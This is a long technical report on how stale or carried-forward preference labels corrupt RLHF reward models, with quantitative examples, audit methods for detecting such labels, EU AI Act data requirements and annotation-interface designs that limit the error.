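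The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell to half its original size at 16.3 percent corruption in the smaller model and 32.6 percent in the larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the halfway point is 24 percent for a response that should win 70 percent of the time and 19 percent for one that should win 90 percent, so these results are roughly as expected. For the old verdicts in the conciseness example, the halfway point is also about 19 percent.

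Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher, fell only slightly. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10 percent corruption, 2.5 at 20 percent and 4.5 at 30 percent. But at 10 percent corruption, the model already disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on about 11 percent of test pairs. These figures imply that about 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

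The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption. This is a particular worry for a project that has just started to reward brevity, since even random errors seem to make this kind of reward model score longer responses higher.

Wu also swapped the labels on a selected 30 percent of pairs. Swapping those with the largest score gaps left most of what the model had learned intact, but swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Annotators are probably most likely to leave wrong defaults uncorrected on close pairs, so a carry-forward default could concentrate errors where they do the most harm. However, Wu reversed all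 of the closest pairs, and a default would leave many of them correct.

Both models are small by current standards, and HH-RLHF dates from 2022. Wu puts the error rate in its labels at 10 to 15 percent before any swaps, but an automatic error detector used in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 39 percent of the dataset. The same detector flagged under 4 percent of HelpSteer, another dataset labeled by people. The detector may flag many pairs on which people reasonably disagree, but the gap suggests that adding the same amount of corruption to other datasets could have quite different effects.

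### The case that reward models tolerate noise

Other experiments have found reward models fairly robust. Wu cites earlier work in which they tolerated random flips of up to 30 or 40 percent of labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from −3 to 3, which record how much better one response is. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, its accuracy was 84.3 percent with the original ratings. Accuracy fell to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the ratings replaced by random values, and to 75.7 percent with half replaced.

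Replacing a rating at random is milder than flipping it, because only three of the seven possible values favor the wrong response. With half of the ratings replaced, about 21 percent of labels favored the wrong response. The result therefore supports the view that reward models tolerate moderate random error, though accuracy fell by almost 9 points.

The same study tested what it calls systematic noise, which moved ratings one step up or down the scale. Accuracy was 84.6 percent even when every rating moved. But each rating was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancelled. Errors in anchored labels would not cancel if the displayed values all reflected an old guideline.

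Other evidence suggests that wrong labels do more harm. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that reward models based on the Bradley–Terry model get worse once more than 10 percent of labels are wrong, and Xu and colleagues cite another that a 10 percent increase in flipped labels reduced a language model's win rate by 30 percent. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Random flips shrink score gaps long before they reverse many rankings, so a reward model will look robust on a benchmark that checks only rankings.

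Larger models do somewhat better, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on labels that rate a single response as good or bad. It flipped some of the labels, with a probability that depended on the response. Without any correction for these errors, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters explained 64 percent of the variation in the clean test labels, and one with 70 billion explained 67 percent. With the paper's correction, the smaller model reached 78 percent.

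The evidence that reward models tolerate label errors is strongest when the errors are independent, equally likely in either direction, and present in well under half the labels. Errors from carrying forward the previous left or right choice meet these conditions fairly well if the tool shuffles the sides for every pair. Verdicts carried over from an old guideline do not meet them, and none of these experiments tested errors that all favored an earlier standard.

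### Correcting for noise during training

If a developer knows how often labels flip, it is possible to correct the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for direct preference optimization:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε).

Applied to the reward model's loss, this correction effectively replaces an observed win rate w with (w − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. If concise answers truly win 70 percent of comparisons but 20 percent of labels flip at random, the observed win rate is 62 percent, and the correction recovers the true one, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the labels contain no information about which answer was preferred.

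The same correction fails when the errors come from carried-forward labels. If 20 percent of labels are carried forward, it raises the win rate of concise answers from 60 to 67 percent, for a lead of 0.69. But it also raises the win rate of accurate answers from 70 to 83 percent, for a lead of 1.61, even though the accuracy labels were already right. The two leads should be equal, but the correction reduces the lead for conciseness from 48 to 43 percent of the lead for accuracy. If half of the labels are carried forward, the correction raises the win rate of long answers from 55 to 58 percent.

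Newer methods estimate a separate error rate for each item. Xu and colleagues predict it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap in score. They estimate these rates from the noisy labels themselves, relying on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual mistakes. That assumption makes sense for scattered errors, but labels that follow an old guideline share a general pattern, so a network might well learn it early.

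Filtering could have a similar problem. SelectiveRM, the method in Pan and colleagues' paper on optimal transport, drops labels that disagree with those of similar items. If most labels in part of the dataset still follow the old guideline, the filter could drop the updated ones. Even with few stale labels, it might discard some of the 30 percent of comparisons that long answers should win.

Pan and colleagues' CleanRM uses a small set of clean labels alongside the noisy ones. Without clean labels, it is generally impossible to work out the error rates. For example, if concise answers win 60 percent of recorded comparisons, the correct figure could be 60 percent with no errors, 67 percent with a fifth of labels flipped at random, or 70 percent with a fifth carried over from the old guideline.

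CleanRM set aside 5 percent of the clean data to estimate the probability that each of the other labels had flipped. On HelpSteer, the uncorrected model did worse than predicting the average label every time. Correcting with a single error rate let the model explain 10 percent of the variation in the clean labels, and estimating a rate for each item raised this to 34 percent. A language model trained against the corrected reward model also did better on HarmBench, a safety test, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.67 for one trained against the uncorrected reward model.

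These results are encouraging for projects with stale labels, although CleanRM doesn't yet handle pairwise comparisons. Even a simple check could reveal a serious problem. If labelers judged 150 pairs, or 5 percent of the 3,000 labels, on blank forms under the new guideline, the project would expect concise answers to win about 70 percent of them, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That is enough to show that the 60 percent win rate in the main dataset is probably too low, but not to estimate the error for every topic and type of response.

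### Optimizing a flawed score

Training a language model against the scores can magnify a small error. Developers usually reward high scores but penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, which Xu and colleagues use in their derivation, a response's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(score / β).

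Suppose the language model initially writes concise and long answers equally often, and β is 0.25. After training with correct labels, it writes concise answers 97 percent of the time. With 20 percent of labels carried over, the figure is 84 percent. With 50 percent carried over, concise answers win 45 percent of the labeled comparisons, but the trained model writes them only 31 percent of the time. With the same labels and a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it writes them 12 percent of the time.

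In the usual account of over-optimization, a score is helpful at first and misleading later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the best-known result, from a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues. As a language model moves away from its starting point, the true quality of its responses first rises with the square root of the distance, then levels off or falls.

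Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance moved (measured as KL divergence), the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Moving farther than about ln M brings no further improvement and risks over-optimization. The formula was tested using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fit well, even when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

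The formula suggests that losing independent labels is a fairly small problem, since going from 3,000 effective labels to 1,000 would reduce the achievable improvement by only about 7 percent. This is a loose application, because the theory assumes that labels are independent once the true scores are given. It also assumes that the noise is centered on those scores, so that more data brings the reward model closer to them. Stale labels break this second assumption. Once the reward model ranks long answers above concise ones, optimization makes the choice of length worse from the first step.

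A reward model's own scores do not show that corrupted labels have made it worse. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best, and graded the picks with an uncorrupted reward model, though the grader was itself small and had learned from imperfect data. With half of the labels swapped, picking the best of 64 was no better than picking at random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the score that the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from more responses, as it would have if the picks had been improving.

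## How an audit can detect carried-forward labels

Auditors have to examine the labels themselves because they can't tell from a reward model's scores that its labels are out of date. The usual check is to measure how often labelers agree, but a carry-forward default raises agreement even when it makes the labels worse.

### How a default inflates agreement

Suppose two labelers judge the same pairs on blank forms. A and B are equally likely to be the better response, and each labeler is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which happens on 68 percent of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, here 50 percent:

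κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

Now suppose the form shows both labelers the same earlier verdict, which is right for 70 percent of pairs. Half the time, each labeler keeps that verdict without looking at the pair, and otherwise judges the pair as before. A labeler then submits the right answer 90 percent of the time when the default is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong (0.5 × 0.8).

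| | Blank form | Same default shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 80% | 75% |
| Pairs on which the labelers agree | 68% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 6% | 16% |

A manager who looked only at agreement would think the labels had improved. Keeping only the pairs on which both labelers agree, a common cleaning method, would also work less well than before, because the share of errors among those pairs has more than doubled.

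Higher agreement doesn't prove that a default did harm. In the parser study by Mikulová and colleagues, agreement rose with prefilled labels and accuracy didn't fall. Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, so the prefilled labels were worth using.

Comparing labelers who saw the default with labelers who didn't is more informative, because the default raises agreement among people who see it and lowers their agreement with everyone else. In the example, a labeler with the default and one with a blank form would agree on only 65 percent of pairs (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) made this comparison with three annotators who saw a model's suggestions and two who didn't. Annotators from different groups agreed with each other as much as the two without suggestions did, so any bias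 from the suggestions was probably mild.

### Traces in ordinary records

A default that copies the last screen position should produce longer runs of A or B. To look for them, an auditor needs each labeler's answers in order. If the tool randomly assigns responses to sides, the better response has an even chance of being on the same side as the last one, so runs should average two labels without the default. If labelers leave the copied position in place for 20 percent of labels and judge the rest, they repeat the last position 60 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the average run grows to 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 labels.

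Shuffling makes this test more reliable than it was for the students whose runs of sentiment labels grew longer, because a change in the mix of responses can't affect which side wins. But labelers' own habits can still hide the copying. In the crowdsourcing task about which of two events came first, workers tended to switch answers. If both answers were equally common, workers with that tendency would repeat their last answer about 43 percent of the time. Preference labelers with the same habit could leave one label in eight at the copied position, and their runs would still average two labels. Run lengths also can't reveal a default that brings back the old verdict on the same pair, since the old verdicts on neighboring pairs are usually unrelated.

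Time per item is most useful when it is very short. Two 300-word responses take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a labeler who submits after ten seconds almost certainly hasn't read both. A long time is weak evidence that they did, as the emissions study by Beck and colleagues showed. An auditor could also check whether a labeler takes longer over longer responses. If the times hardly vary with length, the labeler may not be reading, though an experienced labeler may stop at the first serious mistake.

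Comparing times with and without a default requires some care, because some people are faster than others and some items take longer. Gutiérrez and colleagues dealt with this in their video study by fitting the model

log(time) = β₀ + β₁ × assisted + β₂ × order + β₃ × video length + annotator effect + video effect + error.

The estimate of β₁ was −0.263, which means the proposals cut the time by 23 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 33 percent). A preference project could use word count instead of video length. A shorter time would still be ambiguous, because a default can save clerical work as well as thought.

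The rate at which labelers change defaults is more direct evidence, but an auditor can calculate it only if the tool recorded which defaults it displayed. The rate is also easy to misread. Suppose a careful team and a careless team both change 10 percent of their defaults. The careful team started with 10 percent of defaults wrong and corrected them all. The careless team started with 25 percent wrong, corrected 36 percent of those, as the German survey respondents did, and changed about 1 percent of the correct defaults to wrong labels. The careful team now has no wrong labels, while 17 percent of the careless team's labels are wrong.

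The change rate is more informative after a guideline revision. Suppose experts relabel a random sample of pairs and find that the revision reversed 30 percent of the old verdicts. If labelers change 12 percent of the defaults, they have corrected at most 12 of every 30 outdated verdicts, so at least 60 percent of those are still in place. If the experts' sample has 200 pairs, this minimum could be anywhere from about 50 to 67 percent, given the margin of error.

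Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in labels around events such as guideline updates, which might indicate that working conditions affected the labelers. With a carry-forward default, the worrying sign would instead be that few labels changed after a new guideline that should have changed many.

### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that an annotator sees again without being told. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats in a study of antithesis, the habit of making a claim by rejecting an alternative. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on natural language processing and marked the ones that annoyed them. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early items again under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label 61 times out of 80, and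 the other 67 times.

The form displayed no earlier answers, so these rates (76 and 84 percent) measure how consistent two experienced readers were without a default. They agreed with each other on 74 percent of items. Judgments about which chatbot response is better may be more or less stable than judgments about annoying prose, so each project needs its own baseline.

To estimate how often labelers keep a displayed answer without judging the pair, an auditor can compare how often they repeat their earlier answers when those answers are displayed with a baseline from blank forms. Suppose labelers repeat 76 percent of their answers on blank forms and 88 percent when the form displays the earlier answer. If they either keep the displayed answer without looking at the pair or judge the pair afresh, they keep half of the answers without looking, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88. The true share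 could be lower, since a displayed answer may also remind labelers of reasons that still hold.

The 2019 study of expert annotation also gave its annotators 50 texts a second time without telling them. The three who saw suggestions were about as consistent as the two who didn't, and the study concluded that suggestions had not changed people's decisions much. With only five annotators, it could have missed a moderate effect.

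The interval between an item and its repeat limits what the test can find. The second annotator in the antithesis study found 5.6 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which the annotators labeled on a different day. Only two of that annotator's 80 hidden repeats changed to "annoying", and none changed back, but each repeat was in the same batch as the original, so the test could not detect a change between batches. An auditor looking for labels that a guideline revision made stale likewise has to repeat items from before the revision.

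Annotators can be consistent and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and therefore gives repeated items the same label each time. More elaborate statistical methods, such as the hidden Markov model of Dutch employment contracts, don't solve this problem without a second source of information.

### Planting wrong defaults

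An auditor can plant wrong defaults and measure how many of them labelers miss. The auditor needs pairs whose correct verdict is known, and a way to remove the planted labels before anyone trains on them. If a project plants wrong defaults on 200 of 10,000 pairs and labelers miss 40 percent of them, it will have 80 wrong labels to remove.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Google's translators rejected most of the marks planted on random words, and Beck and colleagues' participants caught typing mistakes far more often than errors they could find only by applying a rule. An audit that planted easily spotted errors would therefore greatly underestimate how many outdated verdicts survive. The best errors to plant are real verdicts that were made before a guideline revision and that experts have since found to be wrong under the new guideline.

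Planting 100 wrong defaults gives a usable estimate of how often labelers leave them in place. If labelers leave 40 unchanged, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. But those 40 errors include mistakes labelers would have made anyway. If they choose the wrong response for 30 percent of the same pairs on blank forms, the default accounts for only 10 of the 40 errors.

Planted errors can also identify people who rarely check, like the one translator in the Google study who kept most of the planted marks. Ten per person would usually be enough to spot someone like that.

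Labelers who find planted errors may become more careful, and the audit would then reflect only how they work during it. Beck and colleagues found no clear sign of added care after three wrong figures at the start of a short task. Labelers who work on a project for months and talk to one another are more likely to notice planted errors.

### Comparing defaults with blank forms

The strongest evidence comes from randomly assigning each pair to a blank form or one prefilled with the earlier verdict. The team can then compare how often labelers submit that verdict on each form. It can also compare how often they are correct, if it knows the right answers.

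To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each form needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments. In the example with two labelers, someone using a blank form would submit the old verdict 62 percent of the time by coincidence (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Someone who saw it as a default would submit it 81 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62). Detecting this difference takes only 85 judgments per form. Detecting the fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 percent takes about 1,090 per form, and experts have to establish the right answer for every pair. A team can therefore learn quite cheaply that a default influences its labels, but finding out whether the influence is harmful costs much more.

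A team that doesn't want to remove the default from half of its pairs can permanently leave a small share of forms blank. If 5 percent are blank, the project needs about 15,500 labels, including about 780 from blank forms, to detect a rise from 62 to 67 percent in how often labelers submit the old verdict. A large project might collect that many labels in an ordinary month.

These figures assume that judgments are independent, so the tool should randomize pairs separately for each labeler. Giving the default to one contractor's staff and blank forms to another's would be far less informative, because people who share training and working conditions tend to make similar judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

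An auditor should measure accuracy against expert verdicts or blank-form labels from other people, because the standard has to be independent of the labels under test. Gutiérrez and colleagues used a consensus that included each volunteer's own labels, which can make volunteers look more accurate than they are. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, for example, each will match the majority of the five 69 percent of the time.

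The comparison can still be biased if labelers skip difficult pairs more often when the form is blank, so the auditor has to count skipped pairs. People who see a default on 95 percent of pairs may also get out of practice at judging without one. Their blank-form labels would then be worse than those of a team that never used defaults, and the comparison would understate the harm.

### Separating stale labels from anchored ones

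When labelers can choose only A or B, the record doesn't show whether a label is stale or anchored. A slider can help the auditor distinguish the two. Suppose labelers give a group of similar pairs an average of 2 on blank forms, but an average of 1 when the form displays an outdated −2. A quarter of them may have left the slider at −2 while the rest chose 2, or all of them may have moved it to about 1. The first case produces a cluster of stale labels at exactly −2. The second shifts the whole distribution, which suggests anchoring or under-updating. Some labels would be at −2 even without the default, so the auditor should subtract the share found there on blank forms. If 30 percent of labels are at −2 with the default and 5 percent are there on blank forms, the default accounts for about 25 percentage points.

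Showing randomly chosen values, as described earlier, gives a clearer test of anchoring. If the form shows −3 to some labelers and −1 to others, any tendency for answers to follow the number comes from the display. Labelers who leave the slider untouched would add to this tendency, so the auditor should also compare the labels that people changed. If those are lower after −3 than after −1, labelers were probably anchored. This isn't conclusive, because the people who correct a −3 may differ from those who correct a −1.

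The experiment proposed earlier, which shows the old verdict beside an empty form, measures how much of the bias comes from leaving a preselected answer alone, but it can't show that a particular label is stale. To establish that, the auditor has to know which guideline the original labeler used and what the verdict should be now. Run lengths and times can suggest that someone copied a label or didn't read the responses, but they can't show whether the copied verdict was out of date.

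### The records an audit needs

Most of these tests are impossible if the tool saves only the winner.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Whether the labeler entered the label, confirmed a displayed one, or left it for the tool to copy | Separate new judgments from reused ones |
| The displayed verdict, its source, and the side each response was on | Calculate how often labelers change defaults, and find copied positions |
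| The guideline version for the original label and for the current one | Find verdicts that a revision may have made stale |
| The order in which each labeler saw the pairs | Measure runs and drift |
| When the labeler opened the form, made each change and submitted it | Find labels submitted too quickly to be new judgments |
| An anonymous labeler ID and the randomly assigned form | Match hidden repeats and compare defaults with blank forms |

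If a preference tool saves "B" both when an annotator confirms a carried-forward label and when the tool only copies it, the saved label doesn't show which happened. In the grammar study by Berzak and colleagues, reviewers had to delete a mark to approve a word, which distinguished approved words from overlooked ones. A tool can also lose the date of the original judgment by giving a copied label the current date, so a label made in March and confirmed in September should keep both dates.

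Public preference datasets rarely contain enough information for this kind of audit. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically include the prompts, the responses and which response won, and often timestamps. Labeler IDs are not reliably available. Information about workload, breaks and what the labeler saw earlier is usually missing, and detailed logs of how the project assigned tasks are often missing too. Ghafouri and colleagues add that widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or temporal metadata needed to test whether preferences are stable, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

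Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's paper is about labeler stress rather than defaults, and it offers a hypothesis and an audit protocol but no results. They suspect that labelers under sustained strain come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, and that language models then learn to write this way. Their protocol would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some purely factual, collect at least five responses to each, and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. They plan a pilot comparing three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, to test whether the measurements are reliable.

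They say that even a positive result would not show that stress caused the pattern, and that showing this would take records about the labelers or a controlled experiment. An audit for defaults that looked only at a model's responses would have the same weakness. A model might write long answers because of stale labels, because labelers really prefer them, or because random label errors made its reward model favor length. A developer with complete label records can look for the cause directly.

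Such records are practical to keep, at least on a small scale. Gutiérrez and colleagues saved the model's proposals, the volunteers' edits, the timings and the final labels for all 180 sessions of their video study, and they plan to release the anonymized data.

### What the law requires

The amended text of the European Union's AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and testing data appropriately, including operations "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers must look for, and take measures against, biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A reward model's bias toward long answers would rarely have these effects.

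These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. The amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 10.

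The EU made these changes in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were the national authorities' arrangements for checking compliance. Any guidance the standards might give on how to record a label is therefore delayed too.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it would not normally apply to preference data for a general-purpose chatbot. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But a company that used preference labels to train or test a high-risk hiring assistant would have to follow Article 10.

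High-risk systems also need technical documentation. As first adopted, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to include datasheets (structured descriptions of a dataset) that cover, where relevant, the training data's origin, selection and labeling procedures. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the documentation and argues that a consistent structure makes systems easier to audit. The July amendments simplified the documentation duties of smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

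Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV mentions defaults or requires a history of each label. A provider could write that "trained staff reviewed all labels" without adding that the tool counted an untouched form as a review. The most relevant requirement may be the one in Article 10 that providers manage their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A team that trains a reward model on preference labels normally assumes that each label records someone's judgment of the two responses under the current guideline. If the tool has a carry-forward default, the team can't support that assumption without knowing which labels people entered, which they confirmed and which the tool copied.

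## Interface designs that limit the error

A project can reuse old verdicts without copying them silently. It can change what the form shows, when the form shows it, or which verdicts it reuses. The table lists seven options.

| Design | Errors it should reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A blank form every time | Stale and anchored labels | A full judgment of every pair |
| A fresh judgment, with the old verdict shown only if the two differ | Stale and anchored labels | A full judgment, plus a second look at disagreements |
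| A reminder followed by the full question | Stale labels | Almost a full judgment |
| Equal work for keeping and changing a verdict | Stale labels | Extra questions about verdicts that still hold |
| Highlighted differences between old and new responses | Stale and under-updated labels, if a response has changed | New software and more reading |
| Expiry of all defaults after a guideline revision | Stale and anchored labels | Relabeling many verdicts that still hold |
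| Reuse only where verdicts rarely change | Stale labels | Blank forms for everything else |

Most of these do little about under-updated labels, for which training in the new guideline is a more likely remedy.

### Judging first and checking later

A blank form may add less time than it seems to. Riley and colleagues found that Google's translators saved 12 percent of their time on Chinese–English and 2 percent on English–German by reviewing a program's marks instead of starting from scratch. The main drawback of a blank form is that it makes no use of the earlier verdict, a second opinion the project has already paid for.

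A tool can use the earlier verdict without letting it influence the new one by having the labeler judge the pair on a blank form first. The tool then compares the two verdicts and asks the labeler about any disagreement. Suppose labelers are wrong on 15 percent of blank forms, and the correct verdict has changed for 10 percent of pairs since the first round. The old verdict is now wrong for 22 percent of pairs (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1). If the errors are independent, the old and new verdicts differ on about 30 percent of pairs, and the new one is right for 62 percent of those.

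The error rate after the check depends on how often labelers settle the disagreements correctly. If they choose correctly 85 percent of the time, about 8 percent of all labels end up wrong, compared with 15 percent without the check. If they always keep the old verdict, 22 percent are wrong. The check helps only if they settle more than 62 percent of disagreements correctly. It may be safer to send the disputed pairs to another labeler who sees neither verdict, though this takes about 30 extra judgments for every 100 pairs.

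Survey research, including the Dutch income experiment by Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders, offers some support for checking answers after people give them. In *Can I just check…?*, Lugtig and Jäckle studied income sources that people mentioned only when an interviewer queried their first answer. Adding these sources reduced measurement error and raised the estimated incomes of poor households, but hardly changed the estimated share of people living in poverty.

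A preference check should ask labelers which response is better under the current guideline, not whether they remember choosing the other one. In the University of Essex experiment, 14 percent of work histories conflicted with what people had said at the previous interview. Jäckle reports that half of the people queried said the earlier answer was correct, having forgotten a job or a period out of work. Accepting the earlier answer made sense in that survey because the question was about the past.

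Interviewers may start to ignore checks if there are too many. The Essex rule for changes in pay flagged 59 percent of people, but in a Canadian survey with a similar rule, only 8.3 percent had a change of more than 10 percent, and a little under a third of those admitted an error. Jäckle concludes that each survey should set its threshold from the changes it observes. A preference project with a slider could set its threshold the same way and query only large reversals.

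### One pair in two designs

In March, a labeler chose Response A, the longer of two replies to a complaint about a vacuum cleaner. The guideline has since changed to favor brevity, so the correct verdict is now B. The pair comes back in September, with the responses on the same sides as before.

| Step | Silent prefilled verdict | Fresh judgment with a later check |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | The complaint and both responses, with A already selected | The complaint and both responses, with nothing selected |
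| What the labeler does | Presses Enter | Reads both responses and selects B |
| Second screen | None | "In March, under the previous guideline, you chose A. Which response is better under the current guideline?" Nothing is selected. |
| What the labeler does | Nothing | Selects B again |
| What the tool records | A, with a September date | First answer B, March verdict A, final answer B, the time of each, and both guideline versions |

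An attentive labeler would have changed A to B in the silent design too, but if the labeler doesn't, the reward model receives an old label that looks new. With the later check, the project also keeps the first answer, which an audit can use as a blank-form label. In the Essex experiment, people's first answers were similar whether or not interviewers had been querying them, so the checks don't seem to have spoiled later answers.

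If the tool collects a new verdict on a blank form and queries the labeler only when it differs from the earlier one, it will miss labelers who still apply the old guideline, because their two verdicts agree. Labelers may also learn that they can skip the second screen by repeating a verdict they remember. The tool could address both problems by also querying a random sample of agreements, with the new rule displayed.

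### Reminders and equal work

One design reminds the labeler "Last time you chose A" and then asks the full question again, with neither option selected. The labeler has to select one, so the tool can't record a verdict that nobody entered, and repeating the old answer takes as much effort as changing it. But seeing the old answer still biases labelers toward it, as the conversation-theme experiment showed.

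The full question can at least expose a careless confirmation. The Essex interviewers asked some people whether their pay was still the same and then asked for the amount, and some of the answers contradicted each other. Jäckle could not tell whether the reminder had led people to overlook a change or the new amounts were wrong, but without the second question nobody would have seen the conflict. For a preference label, the full question is a single choice, so this design takes almost as long as judging first and checking later, and it gives weaker protection. A project that collects only a confirmation can use the "still" wording that Jäckle and Eckman recommend, but it then has no second answer to compare.

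Another approach is to let people keep the old answer but ensure that doing so saves them no work. *A Questionnaire Design for Dependent Interviewing* (Hoogendoorn, 2004) describes the clearest example, a web questionnaire about assets and debts in the CentER Savings Survey, which surveyed a Dutch panel of 2,000 households every year. Bank experts had complained that the answers varied too much to be realistic. For instance, about 7.5 percent of respondents reported that their mortgage debt had changed by more than half in a year. Respondents had also complained about having to describe the same accounts every year.

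The old questionnaire asked people which types of asset they owned, how many of each, and then details such as the bank, account holder and balance. In 2000, Hoogendoorn's team gave previous participants a different version. It began with last year's list of asset types, which they could correct. For each type, it listed last year's items and assumed by default that the person still had them all. Accepting this default led to more questions. For each account, the form asked which details had changed, with only the balance preselected, and then asked for the new balance. To avoid these questions, a person had to change the default and say that the account no longer existed.

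The new form carried forward the bank and the account holder, which rarely change, but asked for a new balance every time. Hoogendoorn compared the changes people reported between 1999 and 2000 on the new form with those reported between 1998 and 1999 on the old one.

| Asset | Reported the same item again | Reported an unchanged value |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accounts | 64% → 92% | 3% → 16% |
| Deposit accounts | 29% → 62% | 10% → 32% |
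| Annuity policies | 25% → 53% | 61% → 67% |
| Cars | 57% → 75% | 16% → 20% |

The first column is encouraging, since few people close a third of their checking accounts every year. The bank experts found the new figures much more plausible, though still too low for checking accounts and annuities. Hoogendoorn also takes the second column as a sign that the design suppressed satisficing, because none of the shares was near 100 percent.

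The second column is less reassuring. The share of people who reported exactly the same checking account balance as a year earlier rose fivefold, or by 13 percentage points, although an unchanged balance is unusual. Hoogendoorn suggests that some people were ignoring negligible changes, but that explains only about 3 of the 13 points, because the share of balances that changed by less than 10 percent or 100 guilders, including those that didn't change, also rose, from 18 to 28 percent. The form displayed the old balance, so some people may have copied it or stayed close to it, even though keeping the old answer took as much work as changing it.

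The design saved little time. The 651 repeat respondents took a median of 896 seconds, compared with 982 for the 932 new respondents. Repeat respondents spent less time identifying their types of asset (55 seconds against 218) but more on the details of checking accounts (167 against 103). Both groups gave the questionnaire 7.0 out of 10 for ease and 7.6 for length. Staff received fewer complaints than in earlier years, though they had not kept a count. Hoogendoorn estimates that the change cost about €25,000 and that losing a respondent costs about €500, so the new form would pay for itself if it stopped 50 people from leaving the panel.

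In this case study, Hoogendoorn did not assign people to the two forms at random, had no time for a pilot test, and compared different years. There were no bank records to check the answers against, so nobody knows how many of the repeated accounts and balances were correct.

A preference tool could ask for a short reason whether the labeler keeps the carried-forward verdict or changes it. Asking for a reason only when the verdict changes could make wrong defaults harder to remove, as requiring corrections did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. But a reason doesn't prove that the labeler judged the pair, since many people in Wu's swap experiment wrote reasons for choosing a response they had rejected. A better follow-up question would be one that labelers can't answer from the old verdict alone, such as whether the shorter reply leaves out anything the customer needs.

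### Showing labelers what has changed

If people keep wrong answers mainly because they can't see the error, making them work harder may not help much. When a model has regenerated one of the responses, the tool could mark what changed, such as a different dose in a long medical answer. Labelers could then see how large the change is, which should reduce stale labels and perhaps under-updated ones.

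Nobody appears to have tested such a display for carried-forward verdicts. The closest evidence comes from *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an interface for comparing two responses to the same prompt. The interface splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In an online study with 160 participants, it raised accuracy by 4.7 percent compared with plain text, and by 6.4 percent when people were unsure of their answer, but added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

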